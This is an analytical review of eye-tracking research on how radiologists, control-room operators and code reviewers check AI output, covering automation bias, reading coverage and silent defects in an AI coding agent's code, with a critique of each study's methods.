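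The result for fixations per word is weaker than it looks because it comes from only four data sets, two of them from a study of children in which experts identified mind wandering by inspecting the eye movements. If the experts treated sparse fixations as a sign of mind wandering, the two would be related by definition. The evidence on skipped words is broader, but two of its seven data sets come from the same study of children.

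Machine-learning programs can combine dozens of measures. Mézière and colleagues cite three studies in which such programs detected mind wandering with better-than-chance accuracies of 59 to 74 percent. But five of the six machine-learning articles in their meta-analysis used the same recordings, so the results do not independently confirm one another.

Accuracy in this range would be of limited use for judging one person on one page. Suppose someone reads 100 pages and their mind wanders on 30 of them. A detector that is right 72 percent of the time on both kinds of page would flag about 22 of those 30, but also about 20 of the 70 pages the person read attentively, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. A program that labeled every page "attentive" would be right on 70 pages, almost as many as the detector, without detecting any mind wandering.

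Self-reports are also an imperfect standard for training such a program. People who report that their mind was wandering don't say when it started, and researchers have analysed periods ranging from 2.5 seconds to two minutes before the question. One study avoided self-reports by inserting errors into stories and treating an overlooked error as a sign of mindless reading. This measure is closer to what matters in a review, although an attentive reader can overlook an error too.

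*The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* notes that most eye-tracking research on mind wandering uses text. The clearest sign of mind wandering in that research, skipped words, has no obvious counterpart on an X-ray, where readers don't have to look at most of the image.

### Looking and noticing

Drew, Võ and Wolfe had to know where the gorilla was and ask about it afterwards to tell that 12 radiologists had looked at it without noticing it. A gaze log alone can help identify a reader's row in the table below, but not their column.

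| | Noticed | Did not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Looked | A reader looks at a nodule and recognises it. The log shows fixations and dwell time on the nodule. | A reader looks at the gorilla while searching for nodules, or at a sentence while thinking about lunch. The log shows fixations and dwell time here too, and they may be just as long. |
| Did not look | A reader detects a large abnormality at the edge of vision, or senses from a glance that the image is abnormal. The log shows no fixation on the abnormality. | A reader searching the lungs never looks at a tumour in the breast. The log shows no fixation on the tumour. |

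## How does AI assistance change where radiologists look?

Radiologists usually look longer at a lesion when AI has marked it, but studies disagree about how much of the rest of the image they search. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) found that radiologists searched less of the breast when they read mammograms with AI. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists searched more of the lungs when chest X-rays came with boxes around suspected nodules.

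### Marks that attract the gaze

An experiment with virtual colonoscopy, also called CT colonography, had already shown that CAD marks attract the gaze. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) describes how Emma Helbren, Thomas Fanshawe and colleagues made two videos of each of 15 flights through the colon, one with CAD marks and one without. They tracked the eyes of 42 readers, 17 of them experienced, who searched the videos for polyps, growths that can turn into cancer.

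With computer-aided detection (CAD), readers' eyes began to follow the polyp after a median of 0.48 seconds, compared with 0.58 seconds without it. Readers correctly identified 87 percent of polyps with CAD and 74 percent without it. The CAD marks could also distract readers, especially inexperienced ones.

Each flight contained only one polyp, so the experiment could not show whether marking one polyp makes readers overlook an unmarked one. Steve Halligan, one of the researchers, pointed out this risk, since CAD misses some polyps. He took the results as a warning to stay vigilant, not as a reason to stop using CAD, because readers found more polyps with it.

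### Mammograms: a narrower search

In the study by Gommers and colleagues, 12 Dutch radiologists read 150 screening mammograms, once without AI and once with it. Half of the mammograms were from women with breast cancer. The AI assigned each examination to one of four risk categories, and the radiologists saw the category as soon as they opened the examination. They could then click a button to display marks on suspicious places, each with a score from 1 to 100.

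The doctoral thesis *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation* (Gommers, 2026) explains how the researchers calculated coverage. They used software to separate the breast from the background, placed a disc with a radius of 2.5 degrees at each fixation, and averaged, across the four images in each examination, the share of the breast that the discs covered. Coverage fell from 11.1 percent without AI to 9.5 percent with it, a drop of about a seventh, and it fell for 10 of the 12 radiologists. The percentages are low partly because the four images filled a monitor 71 cm wide, so each disc covered only a small part of the breast.

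With AI, the radiologists looked at the cancers for longer (5.4 seconds on average, compared with 4.4 without it), but their gaze did not reach the cancers sooner. Their average reading time hardly changed (30.8 seconds with AI and 29.4 without), but they spent 5 seconds less on examinations that the AI rated low risk and about 10 seconds more on those it rated medium-high. In the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025), Gommers suggests that low scores reassured the radiologists and high scores prompted a second, more careful look.

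Overall accuracy, measured by the average area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), rose from 0.93 without AI to 0.97 with it. The AUC is the probability that a reader gives a randomly chosen cancer case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen case without cancer, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The improvement in decisions about whether to call a woman back for tests was less certain. Sensitivity rose from 81.7 to 87.2 percent and specificity from 89.0 to 91.1 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

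The AI alone had an AUC of 0.99, higher than the radiologists achieved with its help. They could have improved their accuracy just by deferring to it, so the improvement does not show that they checked its output well.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe questioned how far the results apply to real screening. In an editorial quoted in Hall's *Mammography Study* (2025), he notes that only about 0.4 percent of people screened in North America have breast cancer. At that rate, 150 mammograms would on average include fewer than one cancer, compared with 75 in the study. Even if AI removed half of the examinations as clearly normal, the share among the rest would only double to 0.8 percent. People search differently when targets are rare, and miss a larger share of them. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues cite eye-tracking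 research in which readers examined chest X-rays for longer when they expected more disease, but were no more accurate.

The high share of cancers could affect the size of the drop in coverage, but it cannot by itself explain the drop, because the radiologists read the same examinations with and without AI. The AI rated only 47 of the 150 examinations low risk, and these were the ones the radiologists read faster. Real screening includes a larger share of low-risk examinations, so coverage might fall further there.

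### Chest X-rays: a wider search

Matsumoto and colleagues asked three radiologists, with 11, 5 and 1 years of experience, to read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes. Of these, 120 contained a single nodule or larger mass. The researchers told the radiologists that the boxes came from an AI with 80 percent sensitivity and specificity, but they had placed the boxes themselves to match those figures.

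With boxes, the radiologists took an average of 4.9 seconds longer per X-ray, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. It reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner and stayed there 1.3 seconds longer. Matsumoto and colleagues describe this pattern as "find fast, verify thoroughly".

However, all three radiologists read the X-rays with boxes first and without boxes at least two weeks later. By the second session they had practised the task on the same 180 images, which could have made them faster and less thorough. The gaze analysis also included only the 96 X-rays on which a box correctly marked the lesion, so it doesn't show how the radiologists searched X-rays that the supposed AI left unmarked.

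Some gaze data were missing too. The researchers counted a recording as usable if the tracker had captured more than half of the gaze samples. For one radiologist, 22 of the 96 recordings without boxes (23 percent) were unusable, while all of the recordings with boxes were usable. More lost samples in the session without boxes could have made coverage look lower there. But the least experienced radiologist, whose median coverage rose from 62 to 74 percent with boxes, had almost no unusable recordings in either session. Missing data are therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase.

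### Correcting a report that AI has filled in

Reviewers of AI output often receive a draft instead of marks on an image. Khoobi, von der Stueck and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, tested how such drafts affect gaze in two medical students and six trainee radiologists. Each read 35 chest X-rays in three ways. In the first session they typed a report in their own words, in the second they filled in a template, and in the third they corrected one that AI had filled in.

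The average time per X-ray fell from 88 seconds for typed reports to 37 for the blank template and 25 for the AI's draft. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement with a panel of experts was 0.58 for typed reports, 0.60 for the blank template and 0.71 for the AI's draft. The AI alone scored 0.81, so here too readers could have gained accuracy by accepting its answers.

The readers averaged 205 eye movements (saccades) on the X-ray with typed reports, 123 with the blank template and 97 with the AI's draft. Most of this drop came between typed reports and the blank template, before AI was involved. The readers also looked less at the tops of the lungs when they used a template, with or without AI, probably because it directed them to a fixed list of findings that they could mostly judge from other parts of the image.

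The four less experienced readers fixated on the X-ray for an average of 16.5 seconds when they filled in the template themselves and 8.8 seconds when they corrected the AI's draft. For the four more experienced readers, the figures were 6.1 and 6.5 seconds. This pattern would fit less experienced readers relying on the draft and more experienced readers keeping to their usual search. But no gaze measure differed significantly between the two template sessions. With four readers in each group, the study could easily have missed a real effect, and the apparent effect on less experienced readers could also be due to chance or practice.

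### Why the results conflict

| Study | Readers | What the AI showed | AI session | Search with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gommers and colleagues | 12 | Risk category at once, marks on request | Last | Breast coverage 11.1% → 9.5% |
| Matsumoto and colleagues | 3 | Simulated boxes at once | First | Lung coverage up 10.5 points |
| Khoobi and colleagues | 8 | A filled-in report template | Last | Saccades on the X-ray 123 → 97 (not significant) |

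In all three studies, readers searched less in the later session, whether or not that session used AI. Repetition could therefore explain the direction of every result in the table's last column.

Familiarity with the images explains some of the other results less well. The radiologists in the mammogram study waited at least 52 days between sessions. They typically read about 11,000 examinations a year, so they would have read roughly 1,500 others in the meantime. If they had rushed through familiar images, both their reading time and their time on the cancers should have fallen, but reading time stayed about the same and time on the cancers rose.

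Repetition is a more plausible explanation for the chest X-ray results. When the radiologists returned after as little as two weeks to read without boxes, they read faster, moved their eyes less, covered less lung and spent less time on the lesions. Practice could produce all of these changes. The only result it doesn't explain is the time to reach the lesion, which familiarity should have shortened in the second session but which was shorter in the first, when the lesion had a box around it.

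The studies also averaged over different images. Matsumoto and colleagues included only X-rays with a correct box, whereas Gommers and colleagues averaged coverage over all 150 mammograms, including the 47 that the AI rated low risk. Coverage could have fallen on those 47 and risen on those rated higher, just as reading time did. If so, both studies would show the same behaviour, in which readers search more when AI flags a possible abnormality and less when it does not. Gommers and colleagues could test this by calculating coverage separately for each risk category.

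The two groups of radiologists also had different reasons to search outside the AI's marks. Those reading chest X-rays had just been told that the AI missed one nodule in five. Those reading mammograms used a commercial product and saw its overall risk label before they began to search. Unlike a box, a "low risk" label applies directly to the whole examination.

Differences in how the studies calculated coverage could also matter. Gommers and colleagues counted only the area around fixations. Matsumoto and colleagues counted 50-pixel-wide grid cells along the gaze path, with a 50-pixel margin around it, which included places the eyes only jumped over. With this grid method, a reader who compares a boxed spot with similar tissue elsewhere can gain a lot of coverage from a few saccades.

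This probably doesn't account for the whole increase. The radiologists spent 4.9 seconds longer on each X-ray with boxes, but only 1.3 of those seconds on the lesion. The other 3.6 seconds are enough for about ten more fixations elsewhere, although the radiologists may have spent some of that time recording the answer. Running both calculations on both sets of recordings would show how much the method affects the result.

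The effect of AI may also depend on whether its advice is correct. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), Taib and colleagues found that only false AI suggestions changed radiologists' visual search.

### Showing the marks before or after the reader's own search

Software can display its marks as soon as the reader opens an image, which radiologists call concurrent reading, or only after the reader has finished searching, which they call second reading. Second reading preserves an independent search but should in principle take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* (2026) combined studies of lung nodule detection on CT and found that AI added an average of 78 seconds per scan in second reading and saved an average of 11 seconds in concurrent reading, though neither difference was statistically significant.

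The mammogram study used a compromise, showing the risk category from the start and the marks only on request. The radiologists covered 7.5 percent of the breast before they opened the marks and 4.7 percent afterwards. Gommers concludes that this arrangement seems to preserve radiologists' own search strategies. That is open to doubt, because 7.5 percent is about a third less than the 11.1 percent they covered without AI. They may have stopped searching early because they had seen the risk category, or because they knew they could open the marks with one click. The comparison is rough, though, since a reading without AI also includes second looks that a radiologist with AI might save until the marks are visible.

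Gommers later compared the two displays. Nine radiologists read another 150 mammograms three times each: without AI, with the marks on request, and with the marks displayed at once. This time the order of the sessions was random. The AUC was 0.80 without AI and 0.83 with either display, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Average reading time was 32 seconds without AI and 35 seconds with either display.

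The timing of the marks therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy or speed, although seven of the nine radiologists preferred to request them. But the radiologists saw the AI's risk category immediately in both AI conditions, so neither condition required them to form an opinion before seeing the AI's assessment. Three of the radiologists said they would have liked to request the category as well.

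### Efficiency or reduced checking?

Gommers and colleagues interpret the combination of lower coverage and higher accuracy as more efficient search. In the thesis, Gommers compares this to experienced radiologists, who cover less of an image than beginners and still perform better. But the same 12 radiologists took part in both sessions, so greater expertise doesn't explain the drop in coverage. If AI caused the drop, the radiologists were relying on its information to decide where they didn't need to look.

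The types of error somewhat support the idea that AI made the radiologists' search more efficient. Without AI, they missed cancers in 165 of 900 readings, and in about 21 of those they had never looked at the lesion. With AI, they missed cancers in 115 readings, and in about 10 of those they had never looked at the lesion, even though they searched less of the breast.

However, these cancers were a weak test of the narrower search. The AI rated 59 of the 75 cancer cases very high risk and none low risk, so radiologists could not have missed a cancer by searching less in examinations labeled "low risk."

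Accuracy can rise with AI even as checking gets worse. In a hypothetical set of 100 cancers, AI marks 90. Without seeing the marks, a radiologist finds 80 percent of both groups, or 72 of the marked cancers and 8 of the unmarked ones. With the marks, the radiologist finds 88 of the marked cancers but only 4 of the unmarked ones. The total rises from 80 to 92, but the radiologist catches half as many of the cancers that the AI missed.

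Ordinary practice would rarely expose this problem. If 0.4 percent of examinations contain cancer and AI marks 90 percent of the cancers, only one examination in 2,500 contains a cancer that AI did not mark. A radiologist who reads 10,000 examinations a year would see about four of these.

To tell more efficient searching from reduced checking, researchers would need a test set with many lesions that the AI failed to mark, and readers who completed sessions with and without AI in random order. If readers were only searching more efficiently, they would find as many of the unmarked lesions with AI as without it, despite lower coverage, whereas they would find fewer if they were checking less.

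Gaze data could then help explain the additional misses. If readers never looked at the unmarked lesions, the narrower search would be the likely cause. If they looked at the lesions for as long as before but stopped reporting them, they might be treating the absence of a mark as evidence that the tissue was healthy, and measuring coverage would not reveal this.

The experiment with nine radiologists comes closest to this design. Gommers randomised the order of the sessions, deliberately included 48 examinations on which the AI's score was misleading, and recorded the radiologists' eye movements. AI made the radiologists less accurate on those examinations, and Gommers plans to use the gaze recordings to study how the radiologists searched them.

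## Does gaze reveal that a reader is relying on a wrong AI?

So far, gaze has revealed little about whether a reader is relying on a wrong AI. When AI misses a cancer, radiologists who use it are more likely to miss the cancer too, but their overall eye movements hardly change. Measuring gaze at the missed cancer itself should tell researchers more. But people sometimes look at all the evidence against a computer's wrong answer and accept the answer anyway.

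### Ten experienced readers and an AI that was often wrong

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they judged the same 60 with a commercial AI from Lunit, which scored suspicious regions from 0 to 100 and marked those scoring 10 or more.

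The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer, so it was wrong on nearly half the set.

| Cases | Median accuracy, without → with AI | Gaze, without → with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Sensitivity 71% → 39% | 0.47 → 0.44 fixations per second |
| 14 false alarms | Specificity 21% → 39% | 0.56 → 0.54 seconds per fixation |

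The typical reader caught 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives a *p*-value of 0.002 for this drop, the smallest the exact version of the researchers' test can produce from ten pairs of scores. If the researchers compared one pair per reader, all ten readers did worse with AI.

Readers did better with AI even when it raised a false alarm. The AI had marked something on the mammograms of 14 healthy women, and the typical reader cleared three of these women without AI and five or six with it.

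Press coverage has confused the two gaze results. The researchers' abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the false alarms and reports only the small drop in fixation rate for the cancers that the AI missed. Hall (2026) does the same in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* for the false alarms, quoting the researchers as describing "a quicker, more superficial review" of the false marks. AuntMinnie, however, attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane repeats this in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, writing that readers "dwelled for less time" on the cancer cases and that their search "contracted".

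### Less than one fixation in 25 seconds

The median reading time for a case without marks was 25 seconds, enough for about 12 fixations at the higher rate and 11 at the lower one. If the standard deviation between readings were 3 fixations, an analyst comparing one recording made with AI and one made without would correctly identify the AI recording about 57 percent of the time by always choosing the one with fewer fixations. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

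These rates are unusually low, since people normally make about three fixations a second. At 0.47 a second, fixations of about half a second would fill only a quarter of the reading time. The software probably counted only long fixations, or only those in certain parts of the image, so it could have missed changes in the rest of the search.

Fixations per second is also a poor measure of how much a reader searched. The rate can stay the same even if a reader stops after half the usual time or looks only at the wrong breast.

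Taib and colleagues conclude that readers missed cancers because they searched with less effort when the AI failed to mark the right place. But the misses could also have partly caused the lower rate with AI, because noticing a possible cancer prompts further looks, and readers noticed more of these cancers without AI.

The change in fixation rate (*p* = 0.03) could also be due to chance. If the researchers tested both gaze measures on all four kinds of case (women with and without cancer, each with the AI right or wrong), they made eight comparisons. With eight independent comparisons and no real effects, at least one would have a *p*-value of 0.03 or lower about 22 percent of the time.

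AuntMinnie reports *p* = 0.001 for shorter fixations on false alarms, which looks like stronger evidence. But the exact test cannot produce a value that low from ten pairs of scores, so the researchers probably compared individual readings. Ten readers and 14 cases give 140 pairs, enough for a difference of 20 milliseconds to reach significance. Readings by the same person tend to be similar, so a test that treats them as independent will overstate the evidence.

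Taib and colleagues report that fixation behaviour changed only when the AI was wrong. If that is right, such a change could warn of AI error. But a reader who sees no mark on a mammogram cannot tell from the display whether the AI missed a cancer or correctly found nothing, so any relaxation the missing mark causes should occur in both cases. The study included only six healthy women whose mammograms the AI left unmarked, too few to show that readers searched those mammograms normally.

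Reading time varied more clearly with the AI's output, rising from a median of 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. Software can record reading time without an eye tracker, but this result mainly shows that readers take longer when there are more marks to consider, whether or not the marks are right.

### Did the AI cause the drop in sensitivity?

All ten readers worked without AI first, so any change between the sessions could be due to the AI or to the repetition. Familiarity with the cases doesn't explain the drop in sensitivity well, because readers who remembered them should have found at least as many cancers the second time.

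Readers' general reluctance to call women back for tests explains more of it. Readers who call back fewer women miss more cancers and clear more healthy women, and both happened here. Callbacks fell from 71 to 39 percent for women whose cancers the AI missed, and from 79 to 61 percent for healthy women with false marks.

The fall in callbacks among healthy women gives a rough estimate of how much sensitivity could have been lost to a general reluctance to call women back. On the normal curve used to calculate *d*′, the fall from 79 to 61 percent is a shift of about 0.53 standard deviations. The same shift would have lowered sensitivity on the cancers the AI missed from 71 to about 51 percent. By this estimate, general reluctance accounts for 20 of the 32 percentage points lost, and the other 12 are specific to those cancers. Reluctance could account for more, because false marks probably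 encouraged some callbacks and so hid part of the shift.

The AI could also have caused the reluctance. AuntMinnie shows a healthy woman's mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with AI. This case counts as a false alarm in the study because the scores reached the threshold of 10, but a reader may have taken such low scores as reassurance.

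This affects how to interpret the improvement on false alarms. In an editorial described by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser credits the experienced readers with good judgment about the false marks. But if low scores reassured them, they were relying on the AI in both kinds of case, and its scores happened to help with the healthy women. A comparison group that read the mammograms twice without AI would show how much of the change came from repetition.

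The high share of AI errors also makes the result hard to apply to ordinary screening. Readers who noticed how often the AI was wrong may have trusted it less than they would trust a product that rarely fails, so reliance could be stronger in practice. They also had little experience of reading with AI. But the loss applies only to cancers that the AI misses. If an AI marks 90 of every 100 cancers, a drop of 32 percentage points in detection of the other 10 means that readers miss about three more cancers.

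### Automation bias without gaze data

An experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues avoids the problem of session order. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes 27 radiologists assigning mammograms to categories on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. For each mammogram, they saw a category they believed an AI had suggested. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

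The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 79.7 percent of mammograms when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For moderately experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 81.3 to 24.8 percent, and for very experienced ones from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

Right and wrong suggestions appeared in the same set of 40, so a change between sessions cannot explain these gaps. However, each gap combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. According to the review, the figures should not be applied directly to practice because the AI was simulated.

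A more recent experiment suggests that some explanations of the AI's output can reduce the bias. Readers saw manipulated AI results, with or without a heatmap showing which areas of the image had influenced the AI. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, heatmaps reduced automation bias among junior readers from 41.7 to 20.0 percent. Among the most experienced readers, about one in six manipulated cases still led to a biased decision even with heatmaps.

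Experience therefore reduces reliance on wrong advice but does not eliminate it. Neither result shows whether the readers failed to examine the image or examined it and deferred to the AI. Dratsch's group plans to use eye tracking to study how radiologists reach their decisions with AI.

### A laboratory experiment with a similar pattern

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) had already found a large drop in detection with little change in gaze. In two experiments, they tracked the eyes of 47 people with no medical training as they searched for targets in artificial images filled with visual noise. For some participants, simulated CAD marked 75 percent of the targets.

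In the first experiment, participants found 56 percent of the unmarked targets with CAD and 81 percent without it. Coverage was 40.5 percent with CAD and 42.4 percent without it when the researchers assumed a useful field of 2.1 degrees, and did not differ when they assumed 5 degrees.

The researchers suggested that marks make people feel certain, which leads them to search incompletely. The difference in coverage seems too small to explain the 25-percentage-point loss in detection by itself. If detection had fallen in proportion to coverage, it would have dropped from 81 to about 77 percent, a loss of only 4 points.

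Coverage can stay almost the same because a single fixation adds little to it. On an image 20 degrees square, a disc 2.5 degrees across covers about 1.2 percent of the area. Suppose that in 25 of every 100 searches, marks cause a person to skip the one fixation that would have found the target, and change nothing else. Detection falls by 25 percentage points, but average coverage falls by only 0.3 points. With larger discs, neighbouring fixations are more likely to cover the skipped place, so coverage may not change at all.

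The second experiment, in which the marks gave information about what an item was instead of mainly showing where a target might be, produced the reverse pattern. Participants with CAD covered less of the image but were not significantly worse at finding unmarked targets. A moderate loss could have gone undetected because the 47 participants were split between two experiments. Still, an analyst with only the coverage figures could not have told which kind of CAD did more harm.

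Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, later found that the drawbacks of CAD were greater when targets were rare, as cancers are in screening. They note that several large studies of screening mammography had found no benefit from CAD in detecting breast cancer.

### Gaze at the missed target

Whole-image averages dilute the effect of skipping one place, so a better test is whether the reader ever looked at the lesion that the AI missed. An invented example with 100 such cancers shows what this test could add. The totals match the median sensitivities in the study by Taib and colleagues, but how the misses are divided is hypothetical.

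| Situation | Missed | Never fixated | Fixated but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 29 | 9 | 20 |
| With AI, if readers skip more places | 61 | 41 | 20 |
| With AI, if readers dismiss more of what they see | 61 | 9 | 52 |

A drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second fits either of the last two rows. Counting the cancers that readers never fixated would distinguish between them.

In the mammogram study by Gommers and colleagues, readers using AI had looked at most of the cancers they missed, which suggests that checking for unviewed lesions would find few of the misses. But the AI had flagged most of the cancers, so the result may not apply to cancers that an AI overlooks. Matsumoto and colleagues analysed only X-rays with a correct box, so their results don't show whether gaze reveals reliance on a wrong AI.

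Even gaze at the lesion may not distinguish a reader who dismissed the cancer from one who recognised it. Measuring that gaze also requires knowing where the lesion is, and in ordinary work the reader and the AI may both have missed it.

### Operators who opened the evidence and followed the wrong aid

The clearest evidence on whether people look at information that contradicts an automated answer comes from a simulated control room. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) trained engineering students to supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When something failed, an alarm went off and an automated aid named a cause. The students could check this diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs of earlier values. Each item stayed hidden until they clicked on it, then appeared for 10 seconds.

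The researchers had worked out in advance which items a person needed to confirm or reject each diagnosis, so their log of clicks resembles a record of whether a radiologist ever looked at a particular lesion. A click is weaker evidence of looking than a fixation, although people who open a hidden value presumably do so to see it.

In the first experiment, 42 students each worked with one of three versions of the aid. One only named the cause, another also recommended what to do, and the most automated version carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis. All the students had been warned that the aid was not perfect and that they should check it. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

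Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of 14 students working without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the task was not too hard for them. Eleven of the 18 had opened every item needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis and those who caught it did not differ significantly in the share of necessary items they opened.

A second experiment investigated why people could check everything and still be wrong. In it, 88 students used the most automated version. As soon as they accepted or rejected its final diagnosis, which was incorrect, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked them what information they had looked at and what that information had shown.

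Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, five of them after opening all the necessary items. Four of the five could not correctly report what they had opened. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was much lower. The fourth could not recall how two readings compared. The fifth student reported the contradictory information correctly but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall all the necessary items they had checked.

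Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 people who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the evidence against it. An alarm for unopened items would have caught the other 13 (45 percent). *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), an earlier paper on the second experiment, reports a similar pattern in the group's previous studies, where up to half of those who followed wrong advice had sought out all the information they needed.

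Manzey and colleagues conclude that people can look at contradictory information without processing it attentively, as in inattentional blindness. The students' answers also fit another explanation. The three who remembered normal nitrogen flow may have read the true value, missed its significance, forgotten it, and later recalled the value that fitted the diagnosis. Students who caught the error had a reason to remember the reading, because it had changed their decision. Either way, the log would show a complete check.

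Eye tracking of pilots supports the idea that people can look at the relevant information and still make errors, just as they can after clicking on it. Manzey and colleagues cite a flight-simulator study by Nadine Sarter and colleagues in which pilots looked at the indicator showing their automated flight system's mode but still made errors about the mode.

More complete checking also did not clearly go with fewer errors. In the second experiment, half of the students had experienced a wrong diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the other 44. But the researchers compared checking only in the two groups that worked longest. In those groups, students with an early failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary items while the aid was right, compared with 92.0 percent for the others, yet almost the same number followed the final wrong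 diagnosis (two of 22 against three of 22). Most of the overall difference in errors came from the groups that worked for less time, where none of the 22 students with an early failure followed the final wrong diagnosis, compared with six of the 22 without one.

### Slowing down when the evidence disagrees

In the first experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each item than they had when the aid was right, while students who followed the wrong diagnosis continued at their usual pace. Time per item separated the two groups better than the number of items they opened.

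The students may have slowed down after they noticed the contradiction, while they worked out what was wrong. The slowdown would then be a sign that they had caught the error, but would not explain how. A radiologist might similarly look longer at tissue that does not fit the AI's answer.

This pattern would be hard to use as a warning during real work. While the aid was right, the students who later missed its error spent as long on each item as those who caught it, so their earlier records did not show who would miss it. A steady pace does not show that a person has missed something either, because everyone kept a steady pace when there was no contradiction to notice. A supervisor would already have to know that the aid was wrong to interpret a steady pace.

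## Do these measures work for AI-written code, text and the work of AI agents?

Researchers have tracked people's eyes as they review AI-written code and text, and can measure how long they look at each passage. So far, these measures distinguish poorly between reviewers who catch an error and those who miss it. In an experiment with a coding agent, Dissanayake and colleagues found that time spent on a task predicted whether people fixed a hidden defect much better than their eye movements did.

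### Errors without a location

A page of text or code has a bounded area, like a lung scan, so an analyst could calculate the share of its lines that a reviewer looked at. But many errors in text, unlike a nodule, have no single location, so the analyst can't draw a region of interest around them.

Gaze measures fail most clearly when the error is an omission. If an AI-drafted note of a consultation leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, a reviewer can read every word without looking at the error. To find it, the reviewer must compare the note with a recording or with their memory of the conversation. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to recognise what is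 absent.

Other errors involve a mismatch between two facts. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of an AI that suggests reviews every six months for glaucoma patients who don't reliably follow their treatment and need to be seen every three months. The interval looks reasonable until the reviewer connects it with the patient's history. An AI may also recommend something that contradicts the hospital's current protocol, and the evidence of that error isn't in the document.

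Code has similar errors. In one task that Dissanayake and colleagues set, a function had to merge duplicate tags regardless of capital letters, so that "HIIT" and "hiit" became one. The first step of the agent's code did this correctly, but the final sorting step again distinguished capital from lowercase letters. A reviewer who read only the first step could reasonably conclude that the code met the requirement. A gaze record can show that someone looked at both steps, but not that they compared them. A look back from the sorting step to the first step would hint at a comparison, much like the comparison glances that radiologists make when they are unsure about a spot.

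Reviewers can miss an error with an exact position even when they look straight at it. In another task, the agent wrote "<=" where the code needed "<", so the program merged two classes that ran back to back in the same room. A reviewer who didn't think about back-to-back classes could read the symbol correctly and see nothing wrong with it. Only one of 12 participants fixed this defect, the lowest share for any of the six tasks.

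### A coding agent with silent defects

The 36 participants in this experiment knew at least basic Python and wore glasses that recorded their gaze. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the task's automatic checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and reopen the task description.

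Dissanayake and colleagues measured each of the three kinds of oversight they distinguish. For perceived oversight, participants rated their confidence in the solution and how thoroughly they had checked it. For behavioural oversight, the researchers logged actions such as running the code or rereading the requirements. For effective oversight, they recorded whether the participant had fixed the defect.

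Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 tasks they failed (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their thoroughness ratings were more informative. The 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves an average of 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they fixed it.

The gaze measures gave contradictory answers.

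| Measure | Defect fixed | Defect missed | Same person, fixed compared with missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixations per minute | 147 | 167 | 7 more |
| Saccades per minute | 169 | 197 | no significant difference |
| Average size of saccade | 7.1° | 8.4° | no significant difference |

Across all tasks, success was associated with fewer fixations per minute, but the association reversed when the researchers compared the same person's two tasks.

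The overall averages can point the opposite way from the comparison within the 16 participants who fixed one of their two defects, because the averages also include people who fixed both or neither. The totals imply that six fixed both and 14 fixed neither. To reverse the result, the 14 must have had much higher fixation rates than the six, by roughly 25 to 55 fixations a minute if the 16 were close to average. Skill could explain this gap. Advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, and experienced programmers may move their eyes less when they read code. If so, a company that used the overall averages to flag hasty reviews would mostly flag its less experienced programmers. Among any one programmer's reviews, it would tend to flag those in which the programmer was more likely to fix the defect.

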